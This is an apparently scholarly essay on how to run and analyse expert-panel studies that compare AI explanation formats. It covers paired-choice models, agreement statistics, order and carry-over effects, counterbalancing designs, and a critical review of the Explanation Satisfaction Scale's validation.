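Forced choices hide the same wish. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2024) showed 54 medical professionals ten images from inside the bowel. A model had classified each image as showing a polyp (a growth that can become cancerous) or not. Participants had to pick the more helpful of two heat maps explaining each prediction. One map, made with GradCAM, coloured the regions that mattered most to the model. The other, made with SHAP, coloured patches that supported or opposed the prediction.

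At the end, the researchers asked which type of explanation would be useful in clinical practice, and offered more options than in the forced choice. Of the 54 people, 30 chose GradCAM alone, 3 chose SHAP alone, 14 wanted both, 4 said either would do, and 3 wanted neither. So 21 people gave an answer that the forced choice had not allowed.

The simplest remedy is to offer "both", "neither" and "no difference" as answers. If many experts want two formats together, the developer should test the combination as a separate format, because it takes longer to read and may be worse than either format alone.

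The two heat maps differed in both explanation method and colours. An intensive-care study with 206 clinicians used only SHAP and presented its values in three displays: a force plot, a bar chart and a heatmap, each adapted to show changes over time. The clinicians considered the heatmap the most useful. They also answered comprehension questions with right answers, which any of the four study methods can include with little extra work.

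### Judging formats alone or side by side

People may prefer one option when they see two together and the other when they judge each alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer who would use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had an average grade of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 programs but had an average grade of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one. All of them said what salary they would pay. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the averages:

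| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The $2,000 difference among students who saw both candidates could be due to chance, but the reversal between the two rows was highly significant.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade, but they had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. When he asked how clear an idea they had of each, on a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience. Students who saw one candidate therefore relied mainly on the grade. Those who saw both could tell that 70 programs was much more than 10, so they gave experience more weight.

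When people judge options separately, they can even value the worse one more. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set that had the same 24 plus seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets together valued the larger one more.

I expect similar effects with explanations. It is easy to judge whether a text reads well, but harder to notice what it omits. A cardiologist who sees only a text about two laboratory values may be satisfied with it. If she sees it next to a chart of all seven values, the omission is obvious. As with the dishes, she may also rate the chart below one that shows only five of the values if the other two look medically odd.

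Expertise should reduce these effects but probably won't remove them. According to Hsee and colleagues, an attribute becomes easier to judge when people know its average or its range. Cardiologists know these for laboratory values, but few have seen enough AI explanations to know how detailed one can be.

This matters because experts at work normally see only one format, chosen by the developer or the hospital, unless the tool lets them switch. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* likens this kind of situation to an election, in which voters compare the candidates but then judge the winner alone. Side-by-side scores therefore help predict which format a purchasing committee would choose, while separate scores better predict how satisfied the daily users will be.

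Separate evaluation can miss a serious omission, so it isn't always better than side-by-side evaluation. But *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* argues that side-by-side evaluation can give too much weight to differences that hardly affect people's experience. For example, a slightly better colour scheme might decide a comparison even though nobody would notice it after a week of use. The paper concludes that neither method is reliable in general.

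Experts who see the formats one after another can still compare them, because they remember the earlier ones. If each expert on the invented panel rates all three formats in turn, only her first rating is free of comparison. Rotating the starting format gives four such ratings per format. The researchers can then show all three formats together and ask for a ranking in the same session.

### Turning paired choices into strengths

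The Bradley–Terry model summarizes paired choices by giving each format a strength, s. The probability that format i beats format j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose each of the 12 experts compares each pair of formats once. The text beats the chart 9–3, the text beats the counterfactual 8–4, and the chart beats the counterfactual 7–5. That makes 17 wins for the text, 10 for the chart and 9 for the counterfactual.

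Software looks for the strengths that make these results most likely. At these strengths, the number of wins that the model predicts for each format equals the number it actually got. Only the ratios matter, so we can set the counterfactual's strength to 1. The strengths are then about 2.6 for the text, 1.1 for the chart and 1 for the counterfactual. For the text, the model predicts

12 × 2.6 / (2.6 + 1.1) + 12 × 2.6 / (2.6 + 1) ≈ 8.4 + 8.7 ≈ 17 wins

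The model estimates a 70% chance that the text beats the chart, although the text won 75% of their direct comparisons. The estimate is lower because it also includes both formats' results against the counterfactual. The model rates the chart and the counterfactual almost equally.

With only two formats, the ratio of strengths is the odds of winning. For the phone company texts, Rossberg and colleagues estimated odds of 1.82 to 1 in favour of the easier version after allowing for differences between participants, which gives it a 1.82 / 2.82, or 64.5%, probability of winning.

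A strength of 2.6 does not mean that the text is 2.6 times as good, or good at all. The model also assumes that all the formats fit on one scale, which may be false. If text beat chart 8–4, chart beat counterfactual 8–4 and counterfactual beat text 8–4, every format would have 12 wins and the same strength. The model would predict a 50% chance in every pair and would not show this pattern, so researchers should always report the raw results too.

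Individual experts can also give circular answers, preferring text to chart, chart to counterfactual and counterfactual to text. An expert who guesses has a one in four chance of doing this, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. If about three of the 12 experts give circular answers, the group may well be guessing.

### Testing whether rankings agree

If none of the 12 experts gave circular answers, each expert's choices rank the three formats. A format's rank from an expert is one plus the number of comparisons it lost. Added across the experts, the ranks come to 19 for the text, 26 for the chart and 27 for the counterfactual. If the experts had no shared preference, each sum would be close to 24.

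Kendall's W measures how far a group's rankings agree, from 0 for no shared order to 1 for identical rankings. For m experts and k formats,

W = 12S / (m²(k³ − k))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the rank sums and their average. Here S = (−5)² + 2² + 3² = 38, so W = 12 × 38 / (144 × 24) = 0.13. Even experts who rank at random will agree a little by accident, and their average W is 1/m, or 0.08 for a panel of 12.

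The Friedman test asks whether the rank sums differ by more than chance would explain. Its statistic is

Q = m(k − 1)W

For the panel, Q = 12 × 2 × 0.13 = 3.2. With three formats, Q has to exceed about 6 to be significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 3.2 or more about 20% of the time. The panel's results therefore don't show that experts in general prefer the text, despite its strength of 2.6.

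The preferences in the heart failure interviews were much clearer. The average ranks that Haas and colleagues report imply rank sums of 19, 33 and 38, which give a W of 0.43 and a Q of 12.9. A Q this large would occur by chance in only about one in 600 studies. The test does not identify which formats differ, but most of the effect comes from the SHAP chart.

Experts can have strong preferences even when W is low. If six experts rank the formats in the order text, chart, counterfactual and the other six rank them in reverse, W is 0. The developer should then consider offering both text and counterfactual explanations instead of concluding that the experts have no preference.

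*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) shows why researchers should report agreement. Twelve people recruited online, again not domain experts, ranked three texts explaining why a model was uncertain whether a claim was true. The criteria were helpfulness, coverage, lack of redundancy, consistency and overall quality. Two of the texts came from variants of a new method and one from an ordinary prompt. The new method took 67–78% of first places, depending on the criterion, which the paper presents as a consistent preference.

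Two of the three texts used the new method, so it would have taken 67% of first places by chance. For overall quality, it took 68%. The average ranks for overall quality were also very close, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the new variants and 1.97 for the ordinary prompt. Of the paper's 20 values of W, one for each criterion and set of claims, 18 are below 0.16. The participants may have slightly preferred the new texts in some respects, but the evidence is weak. An automatic test found that the new texts were better at naming the words that had influenced the model's uncertainty, but the rankings barely reflected this.

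Raters can share a preference for one format even when a statistic for their agreement is close to 0. Hicks and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.049 for doctors' choices between heat maps, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and conclude that there was no consensus on a preferred method. However, kappa counts agreement due to a format's overall popularity as chance. If every doctor had an 80% chance of choosing GradCAM on every image, two doctors would agree 68% of the time and kappa would still be 0. The low value mainly shows that the doctors did not agree on which images suited which map.

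### Questions worded as comparisons

Researchers can also build the comparison into the questionnaire. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) studied explanations for why a product review was probably fake or genuine. Each of the 166 participants, all online shoppers, saw six reviews with two explanations side by side. One was written by a language model, and the other highlighted words in the review. Participants answered items such as "I am more satisfied with the explanation" on a five-point scale from "much better" for one format to "much better" for the other.

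The researchers scored the answers from −2 to +2, with positive values favouring the text. The text won on all six qualities:

| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Decision support | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Lower mental effort | 0.83 |

This wording records how strongly people prefer one format, which a ranking does not, and lets them say that the formats are about the same. But it doesn't measure how good either format is. A score of +1 could mean that one explanation was excellent and the other good, or that one was poor and the other terrible.

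The six results also overlap. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96. People seem to have formed one overall preference and expressed it in nearly every answer, though mental effort was a partial exception. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the order of the qualities as provisional.

The study can't show that text explains a model better than highlighting does, because the two formats explained different models. The language model classified the reviews itself and then justified its answers, while the highlights came from a separate classifier. The language model was also prompted to give a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so the high scores for trust and persuasiveness partly show that it followed its instructions.

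### What open comments add

Scores don't show what people had in mind when they gave them. In the study by Hicks and colleagues, one participant suggested changing the colours of the SHAP map to red for disease and green for healthy tissue. This participant had misread the map, whose colours showed whether a region supported the model's prediction. Another liked GradCAM because the red area was mostly in the same place as the lesion, which is a judgment of medical plausibility, not of faithfulness.

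Comments can also reveal errors that an average rating would hide. In the heart failure interviews, one cardiologist objected that a sodium value of 155 in a counterfactual would be "incompatible with life". Other cardiologists might put the limit elsewhere, but the developer needs to check the value even though only one person mentioned it.

They are also useful for redesigning the formats. Several of the online shoppers wanted a short text combined with a few highlighted words, and some found the existing texts too long or repetitive. The text scored higher, but the scores did not show how shoppers wanted it changed.

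Comments take time to analyse and leave room for interpretation. Haas and colleagues had two researchers independently classify the comments in eight of the 15 interviews and settle their disagreements before dividing up the rest. It takes less work to ask each expert for one sentence explaining her choice before she sees the next case, while she still remembers the reason.

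## Order effects and how to balance them

An expert who rates several formats in one session has had some practice by the last one, may be tired, and remembers the earlier formats. Suppose three formats are equally good and would each score 3.5 out of 5 when seen first, but ratings rise by 0.3 points with each later position. If all 12 experts on the invented panel see the chart first, the text second and the counterfactual third, the averages are 3.5, 3.8 and 4.1. The counterfactual looks 0.6 points better than the chart only because it came last. Recruiting more experts would not remove this difference if they all saw the formats in the same order.

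### What changes during a session

Practice makes explanations easier to read, but it doesn't always raise ratings. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, radiologists judging the quality of CT images increasingly disliked those from one setting of the reconstruction software as the reviews progressed. A change in ratings that affects only one version is harder to correct than a rise across all versions.

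Fatigue is a risk when experts have to answer many questions. An expert who fills in the eight-item ESS for three formats on six scenarios gives 144 answers, and she may start ticking the same box each time. *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024), in which participants compared descriptions of computer code, kept each session to about an hour to limit fatigue. It did not test whether longer sessions would have changed the ratings.

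Experts can also rate a format differently because it contrasts with the one before it. A short text may look thin right after a chart of all seven laboratory values, much as Hsee's students valued a programmer differently when they could see another candidate.

Anchoring occurs when early information influences later judgments too much. In *First Impressions* (2026), people's ratings followed an AI summary more closely when they saw it before user reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found that the order of two types of explanation did not significantly affect people's decisions. But it displayed one explanation above the other, so readers could easily go back and forth, which they can't do when the formats appear one at a time.

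The order of right and wrong outputs may matter too. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) asked 359 people to check the boxes that a supposed AI had drawn around faces in blurred photos. Everyone saw the same 40 photos, and 60% of the boxes were right. Some people saw most of the errors in the first half and others in the second. On difficult photos with a wrong box, people's final boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19% if most errors had come early and by 24% if most had come late. The effect was small, and the two groups answered a questionnaire about trust and accuracy almost identically. Pesenti and colleagues also describe a stronger result from a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, in which people who saw correct outputs first relied on the AI too much. A panel that includes two wrong outputs among six should therefore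 not put both at the start or both at the end.

Experts may also remember a patient. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read 10 chest X-rays and, at least a day later, 12 more, half of which were new X-rays of patients from the first session. They claimed to remember 50% of the returning patients, but also 20% of the patients they had never seen. Experts would probably be better at recognizing a written case that has a memorable story and is repeated word for word.

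Finally, experts may guess which format the researchers hope will win. In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) played the same video on two identical phones to rickshaw drivers and students in Bangalore. The interviewer said that one phone used her new video player. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer that phone, and about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. Cardiologists have less reason to defer to a developer, but novelty alone can also sway people. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 participants pairs of products that worked identically, and up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new".

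Such effects are usually smaller. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from experiments that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with over 12,000 participants in which revealing the hypothesis made no difference. But the meta-analysis's expected range for a new study runs from 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it, so a developer can't assume that the bias in a particular study is small, or even that it favours the new format.

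### Six orders for 12 experts

Three formats can appear in six orders, so two experts on the invented panel can take each one.

| Experts | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Chart | Text | Counterfactual |
| 3 and 4 | Chart | Counterfactual | Text |
| 5 and 6 | Text | Chart | Counterfactual |
| 7 and 8 | Text | Counterfactual | Chart |
| 9 and 10 | Counterfactual | Chart | Text |
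| 11 and 12 | Counterfactual | Text | Chart |

Each format now appears four times in each position. Its average lift is (4 × 0 + 4 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.3 points, so all three formats score 3.8 and the false difference disappears. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) used this scheme to compare decision trees, feature importance and language, with five participants on each order.

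The lift from appearing later still affects individual experts' comparisons. Expert 1 sees the counterfactual two places after the chart, so her ratings exaggerate its advantage by 0.6 points, while expert 11's ratings understate it by the same amount. Including position in the statistical analysis removes this noise.

Drawing each expert's order at random is less reliable in a small panel. If each of 12 experts is equally likely to start with any of three formats, there is only a 6.5% chance that each format comes first exactly four times. It is better to fix the list of orders and assign the experts to it at random. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, give the same warning about random orders. They reviewed 68 radiology experiments in which readers' memory could have affected the results. In 22, the researchers counterbalanced the conditions,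 but in 14 every reader saw them in the same order.

Losing one expert does little harm. If expert 1 drops out, the average lift becomes 0.33 points for the chart, 0.30 for the text and 0.27 for the counterfactual. Dropout is more worrying when experts stop because they strongly dislike a particular format, since the remaining ratings will then make that format look better than it is.

### Latin squares and Williams designs

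The number of possible orders grows quickly, from six for three formats to 24 for four and 120 for five. A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are formats. Each format appears once in every order and once in every position. For three formats, one such square is:

- chart, text, counterfactual
- text, counterfactual, chart
- counterfactual, chart, text

This cancels any boost from position that is the same for every explanation, but the text comes right after the chart in two of the three orders and the counterfactual never does. If the chart makes the next explanation seem insubstantial and lowers its rating by 0.6 points, the text loses 0.4 points on average and the counterfactual loses nothing.

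A Williams design is a Latin square, or a pair of them, in which each format also comes right after each other format equally often. Medical researchers use such designs to compare several treatments in the same patients. An even number of formats needs only one square. For four formats, A to D, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are enough. An odd number needs two squares, as *Symptomatic Treatment of Vascular Cognitive Impairment (STREAM-VCI)* notes for its own trial. For three formats, the two squares together give the six orders in the table above.

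With all six orders, the text and the counterfactual each follow the chart in two orders and lose 0.2 points on average, so the comparison between them is fair. But the chart never follows itself, so it still looks 0.2 points better than both. Researchers can estimate and remove this advantage by including the preceding format in the analysis. They can also have each expert rate her last format again on a new patient. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* gives repeating the last period as a way to make the design "strongly balanced". Every format, including the chart, would then follow the chart equally often and lose 0.15 points on average.

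### What balancing cannot cancel

These methods work if a format has the same effect on whatever follows it, but carry-over between explanations often depends on which format follows which. An expert who first reads "the high risk mainly reflects a strongly raised NT-proBNP" learns how to read the longest bar in the chart. Seeing the chart first may help her much less with the text, which she could already read.

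Suppose all three formats would score 3.5 on their own, but the chart scores 4.5 whenever the expert has already seen the text. The text comes before the chart in three of the six orders, so the chart averages 4.0 and the others 3.5. Even though the design is balanced, the chart scores half a point higher than it would with a cardiologist who uses only the chart.

Breaks between explanation formats won't remove learning effects. In *Short-term effects of etifoxine on human gut microbiome in healthy men*, a drug trial with a Williams design, participants took each treatment for five days and then waited nine days for its effects to fade. A break can relieve fatigue, but a cardiologist who has learned to read a SHAP chart will probably still be able to read it nine days later. Teaching everyone to read all the formats before the ratings begin would help more, although the results would then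 apply only to trained users.

Another remedy is to avoid the orders that cause problems. *CoAX* (2026) showed each participant two of three versions: no explanation, feature importance or feature attribution. It never showed the version without an explanation second, because participants might have applied what they had learned from the explanations. But participants therefore always used that version without practice, while some had practice before using the others, so only the first sessions allow a clean comparison of all three.

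The researchers can also analyse only each expert's first rating, which is free of carry-over. The invented panel has four first ratings per format. If ratings vary between experts with a standard deviation of one point, two formats would have to differ by about 1.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so this analysis is mainly useful as a check. If the chart is rated highest overall but lowest among the first ratings, the researchers should suspect carry-over.

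A between-subject design, in which each expert sees only one format, avoids carry-over between formats entirely but needs many more experts. Generous and strict raters no longer cancel out, because each rates a different format. To match the precision of n experts who rate all k formats, the study needs about

k × n / (1 − r) experts,

where r is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from some people being more generous than others. If r is 0.5, replacing the 12-person panel takes 3 × 12 / 0.5 = 72 experts. Rossberg and colleagues found shares of 55% and 80% for their two sets of explanations, which would mean 80 or 180 experts. Few developers can recruit that many cardiologists. For most panels, the practical choice is to rotate the formats and check the first ratings.

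Neither rotation nor separate groups will stop experts from trying to please the researchers. In *RAELM* (2026), the main developer of a method for designing software systems briefed and interviewed every expert on the panel. The researchers asked for criticism at the start and probed for negative answers, for example by asking which step an expert would remove. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out bias. A neutral interviewer would have been better.

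### Repeating patients or using new ones

If an expert sees the same patient in all three formats, differences between patients can't distort the comparison. But by the third format, she already knows the case, the prediction and probably the main reasons for it. A counterfactual may then seem clear because she already understood most of it from the earlier explanations, or useless because it adds nothing new.

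Memory of earlier formats is a problem when a study tests understanding or decisions, because an expert's correct answer about the third format may come from the first. An expert who ranks formats, however, needs to remember them. Haygood and colleagues point out that observers who compare images side by side also need to remember one while looking at the other.

Long gaps between sessions reduce experts' memory of what they saw earlier. The median gap in the experiments that Haygood and colleagues reviewed was 14 days. They also cite research in which readers had some memory of images after a few days but no conscious memory of them after 50 days. With three formats, two 50-day gaps would make the study last more than three months, and some experts would probably drop out.

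Showing each expert new patients for each format avoids the problem, as long as no format always gets the easy ones. One way to ensure this is to divide the six scenarios into three sets of two, X, Y and Z. Every expert sees X first, Y second and Z third, while the formats rotate through the six orders in the table. For example, experts 1 and 2 see X with the chart, Y with the text and Z with the counterfactual. Each format gets eight ratings on each set, or 24 in all.

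This balances format against case but doesn't separate the effect of case from the effect of position. If the average rating rises from 3.5 for X to 4.1 for Z, the experts may have got used to the task, or the patients in Z may have been easier to explain. The overall comparison of formats is still fair because all three get the same mixture of cases and positions. However, if text is rated highest only on Z, the researchers can't tell whether it suits those patients or suits tired readers.

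The panel can partly separate the two without extra resources by showing one expert in each pair the sets in the order X, Y, Z and the other in the order Z, Y, X. Sets X and Z then each appear first and last equally often, although Y is always in the middle.

With more participants, researchers can rotate both the order of the cases and which explanation goes with each case. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, tested four ways of ordering the sentences of an explanation on four recommendations, such as a film or a concert. They used a Latin square to match the sentence orders to the recommendations, and four rotations to vary which recommendation came first. This gave 16 schedules for 122 people but did not balance every possible carry-over. The same scheme for three formats and three sets of patients would need nine schedules, or 18 for each format to follow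 every other format equally often.

The experiment also found that sentence order matters within a single explanation. All versions contained the same six sentences, but people answered 86.5% of questions correctly when the order reflected what they had emphasised in their own earlier writing, and 66.0% when it reflected what another participant had emphasised. They could not look back at the explanation while answering, so part of the difference may be due to memory rather than understanding. Still, researchers who compare a text with a chart should list the laboratory values in the same order in both.

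### Explanations added in fixed stages

Some studies deliberately use the same order for everyone. The expert first decides alone, then sees the model's output, and finally sees the explanation too. Haygood and colleagues found that in 22 of 110 experiments, readers saw an image alone and immediately afterwards with extra information, such as marks from a computer system that detects tumours.

This makes sense because the stages can match how clinicians would use the tool. Calculating the weight of advice also requires the expert's unaided estimate, which she can't give after she has seen the model's answer.

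Researchers can't safely attribute a change in the last stage to the explanation, because participants have also had more practice by then. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports a study in which ten clinicians estimated fetal age from the same 65 ultrasound images in three stages, at least a day apart. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have been more confident in the last stage because they were doing the task for the third time. Practice could also have hidden a harmful effect of the explanations.

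A control group would separate these possibilities. Half the experts would get explanations in the last stage, and the others would see the predictions again without them. If confidence rose by 0.3 points with explanations and by 0.2 without, only 0.1 points would be due to the explanations.

For a small panel, it is more practical to split the cases instead. In the last stage, each expert sees explanations for a random half of the images and only predictions for the rest, with the halves swapped for half the panel. Practice then affects images with and without explanations equally. An explanation of one image may still help with the next, which would make the benefit of explanations look smaller than it is. The blood-product study counterbalanced a similar series of conditions, so a fixed order isn't always necessary.

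### Own judgment first or explanation first

Within a single case, it also matters whether experts see the AI's assessment before or after making their own. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding but no further explanation.

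The radiologists who were shown the AI's assessment from the start called it useful on 36% of the images, compared with 17% for those who had to decide before seeing it. The difference was under ten percentage points on the first five images and as much as 30 on the last five, so a short study might have missed it. Each radiologist saw the images in a different random order, so it is unlikely that the difference grew because the later images were better suited to the AI. But with only 19 people split between two groups, even the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

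Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 assessments, which was about 5% of the assessments where they had disagreed with the AI. They may have seen the AI's opinion as extra work. Their lower ratings don't mean that they used the AI less well. On findings where radiologists usually agree, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI's opinion immediately. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse (94% compared with 96%).

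*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference in a trial with 70 physicians. Those who could consult a language model from the start scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who answered alone first scored 82%, which was not significantly different. Nearly everyone in both groups enjoyed using the tool. The physicians who answered alone first also got a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, which gave them a reason to reconsider. All 14 who did not chat with the AI any further still changed something in their answers.

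Researchers should keep the order of steps within a case the same for every explanation format and report that order. If they want to predict satisfaction in daily work, they should use the order the finished tool will use. A study that asks for the expert's own judgment first can measure reliance, but it may underestimate how useful experts would find the same explanation if they saw it immediately.

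## What satisfaction questionnaires ask and how well they were tested

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS) exists in several versions. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues tested nine statements and published eight as the final scale. Their 2023 article, *Measures for explainable AI*, lists seven. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

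| Whether the explanation... | Tested in 2018 | Printed in 2018 | Printed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lets the person understand how the tool works | with different wording | yes | yes |
| is satisfying | yes | yes | yes |
| has enough detail | yes | yes | yes |
| contains irrelevant details | yes | no | no |
| seems complete | yes | yes | yes |
| tells the person how to use the tool | yes | yes | yes |
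| is useful to the person's goals | yes | yes | yes |
| shows how accurate the tool is | yes | yes | yes |
| lets the person judge when to trust the tool | yes | yes | no |

Researchers add up the ratings or average them. Totals range from 8 to 40 in the eight-item version and from 7 to 35 in the seven-item version, so a total of 28 means an average of 3.5 in the first and 4.0 in the second.

The first statement on the printed scale differs in meaning from the version that was tested. People rated whether they understood the explanation in the tested version, but the printed one has them rate whether the explanation lets them understand the tool. A cardiologist can easily understand the explanation "the high risk mainly reflects a strongly raised NT-proBNP" without understanding how the tool works.

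### What goes into the total

The first statement nearly repeats the definition of explanation satisfaction. The others ask about a feeling, the amount of detail, practical usefulness and the tool's accuracy. Very different opinions can therefore produce the same total. Suppose a cardiologist rates two formats on the seven-item version:

| | Understand | Satisfying | Detail | Complete | How to use | Goals | Accuracy | Total |
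|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| Text | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 26 |

The chart needs instructions and some information about accuracy, and the text needs more detail, but the totals don't show this. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) recommend analysing individual questions for a similar reason in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations.

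Most of the statements are about how the tool works, but the explanations in scenario studies usually cover a single output. A SHAP chart for the hypothetical heart failure patient shows what raised her predicted risk to 80%, but not how often the model is wrong or how a clinician should use it. An expert who takes the wording literally should disagree with the statements about use and accuracy, however good the chart is. If the expert gives 1 to those two and 5 to the other five, the total is 27. A colleague who reads the statements more loosely might give the same chart 5 on every statement, for a total of 35.

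In their table of reasons for wanting an explanation, Hoffman and colleagues separate understanding a system in general from understanding one particular decision. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS) mostly covers general understanding of the system.

People don't seem to read the accuracy item very literally. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten experts in machine learning used three explanation methods, including SHAP, and then completed an eight-item ESS. Their median rating for accuracy was 5, the highest possible, although none of the methods directly shows how often a model is right. The participants may have been judging whether the explanations themselves seemed accurate.

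For a scenario study, "I understand why the tool gave this patient a risk of 80%" would be a better statement. But a developer who rewords the statement this way can no longer compare the scores with published ESS scores.

### The goodness checklist

Hoffman and colleagues also published an Explanation Goodness Checklist. Its seven yes/no statements closely resemble the ESS items and cover understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, use, accuracy and trustworthiness. Researchers or domain experts who did not create the explanations complete the checklist by inspecting them, whereas users complete the ESS after working with the system.

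A cardiologist on a typical panel may use the finished tool one day, but so far she has only read a few cases. When she agrees that an explanation is useful to her goals, she is predicting how useful it would be. Her ESS answers are therefore closer to an inspection of the explanation than the scale's instructions intend.

The checklist is too coarse to compare two acceptable formats, because an expert who finds both detailed enough has to answer "yes" for both. It is more useful before the study, when two clinicians from outside the project could go through each format and the developer could fix whatever gets a "no" without taking up the whole panel's time.

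### The 2018 tests of the ESS

Hoffman and colleagues first tested content validity, which is whether a questionnaire's items cover the thing it should measure. They used a method that the psychologist Lawshe published in 1975. Judges classify each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Lawshe's content validity ratio is

CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of judges and n_e is the number who called the item essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them did, 0 if exactly half did, and −1 if none did.

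The judges were 35 attendees of a meeting on explainable AI held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Fifteen identified as computer scientists and three as psychologists, and the paper mentions no physicians. Their answers show what people who build and study these systems think satisfaction should include, but users might have chosen different items.

Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" answers together with "essential" ones, which makes the ratio much higher. For example, if 15 of the 35 judges call an item essential, 12 call it useful and 8 call it unnecessary, Lawshe's formula gives (15 − 17.5) / 17.5 = −0.14. Including the "useful" answers gives (27 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.54.

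Judges answering at random would choose one of the two favourable answers two-thirds of the time, giving an average ratio of 0.33. Under Lawshe's rule, the average would be −0.33. The ratios in the paper range from 0.43 for judges with doctorates to 0.60 for computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the critical value but consider the agreement reasonably high given the number of judges. A ratio of 0.43 is weak support, since it is only 0.10 above the average for random answers.

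Many judges found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. It was the only statement for which agreement meant a lower rating of the explanation.

The researchers then tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. The explanations covered cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. Experts wrote the good ones, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's own institute rated the explanations. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00.

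Some of the printed figures are inconsistent. Eight items rated from 1 to 5 can total at most 40, so an average of 42.75 is impossible on the printed scale, though it would be possible with all nine items, which can total 45. The paper also reports F(1,6) = .455 with p < .08. An F of .455 gives a p-value of about .53, whereas an F of 4.55 gives about .08, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The underlying analysis may well have been correct despite these inconsistencies.

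Even so, the evidence is weak. The paper calls the difference only marginally significant, yet concludes that the scale is valid. The bad explanations were also much worse than anything a developer would normally show to cardiologists. The 12.75-point gap between good and bad explanations is more than twice the 4.9-point gap between the two kinds of explanation in the blood-product study.

The standard deviation of the ratings was 3.40 for the good explanations and 11.46 for the bad ones, so some volunteers were probably quite satisfied with the bad ones. According to one bad explanation, computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up where earlier hurricanes from the same place usually went. This sounds plausible to anyone who doesn't know how forecasting works.

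The section on the scale in *Measures for explainable AI* reports no new tests of the seven-item version. The section still lists trustworthiness as an attribute of satisfaction, although the trust item has been removed.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Hoffman and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to different items go together. For k items,

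alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Suppose eight items each have a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, the totals have a variance of 8 and alpha is 0. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.43, the variance of the totals rises to 8 + 8 × 7 × 0.43 = 32.1, and alpha is 8/7 × (1 − 8/32.1) = 0.86.

The paper, however, gives the average correlation between items as 0.71. With eight items of equal variance, that would produce an alpha of

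8 × 0.71 / (1 + 7 × 0.71) = 0.95

The 0.71 may be the average correlation between each item and the total, which would be almost exactly 0.71 when alpha is 0.86.

The paper also does not make clear whose answers were used to calculate alpha. It reports alpha directly after the ratings from the DARPA meeting. If alpha was calculated from those ratings, a value of 0.86 means that judges who considered one item essential tended to say the same about the others. It would not measure how consistently users rate explanations.

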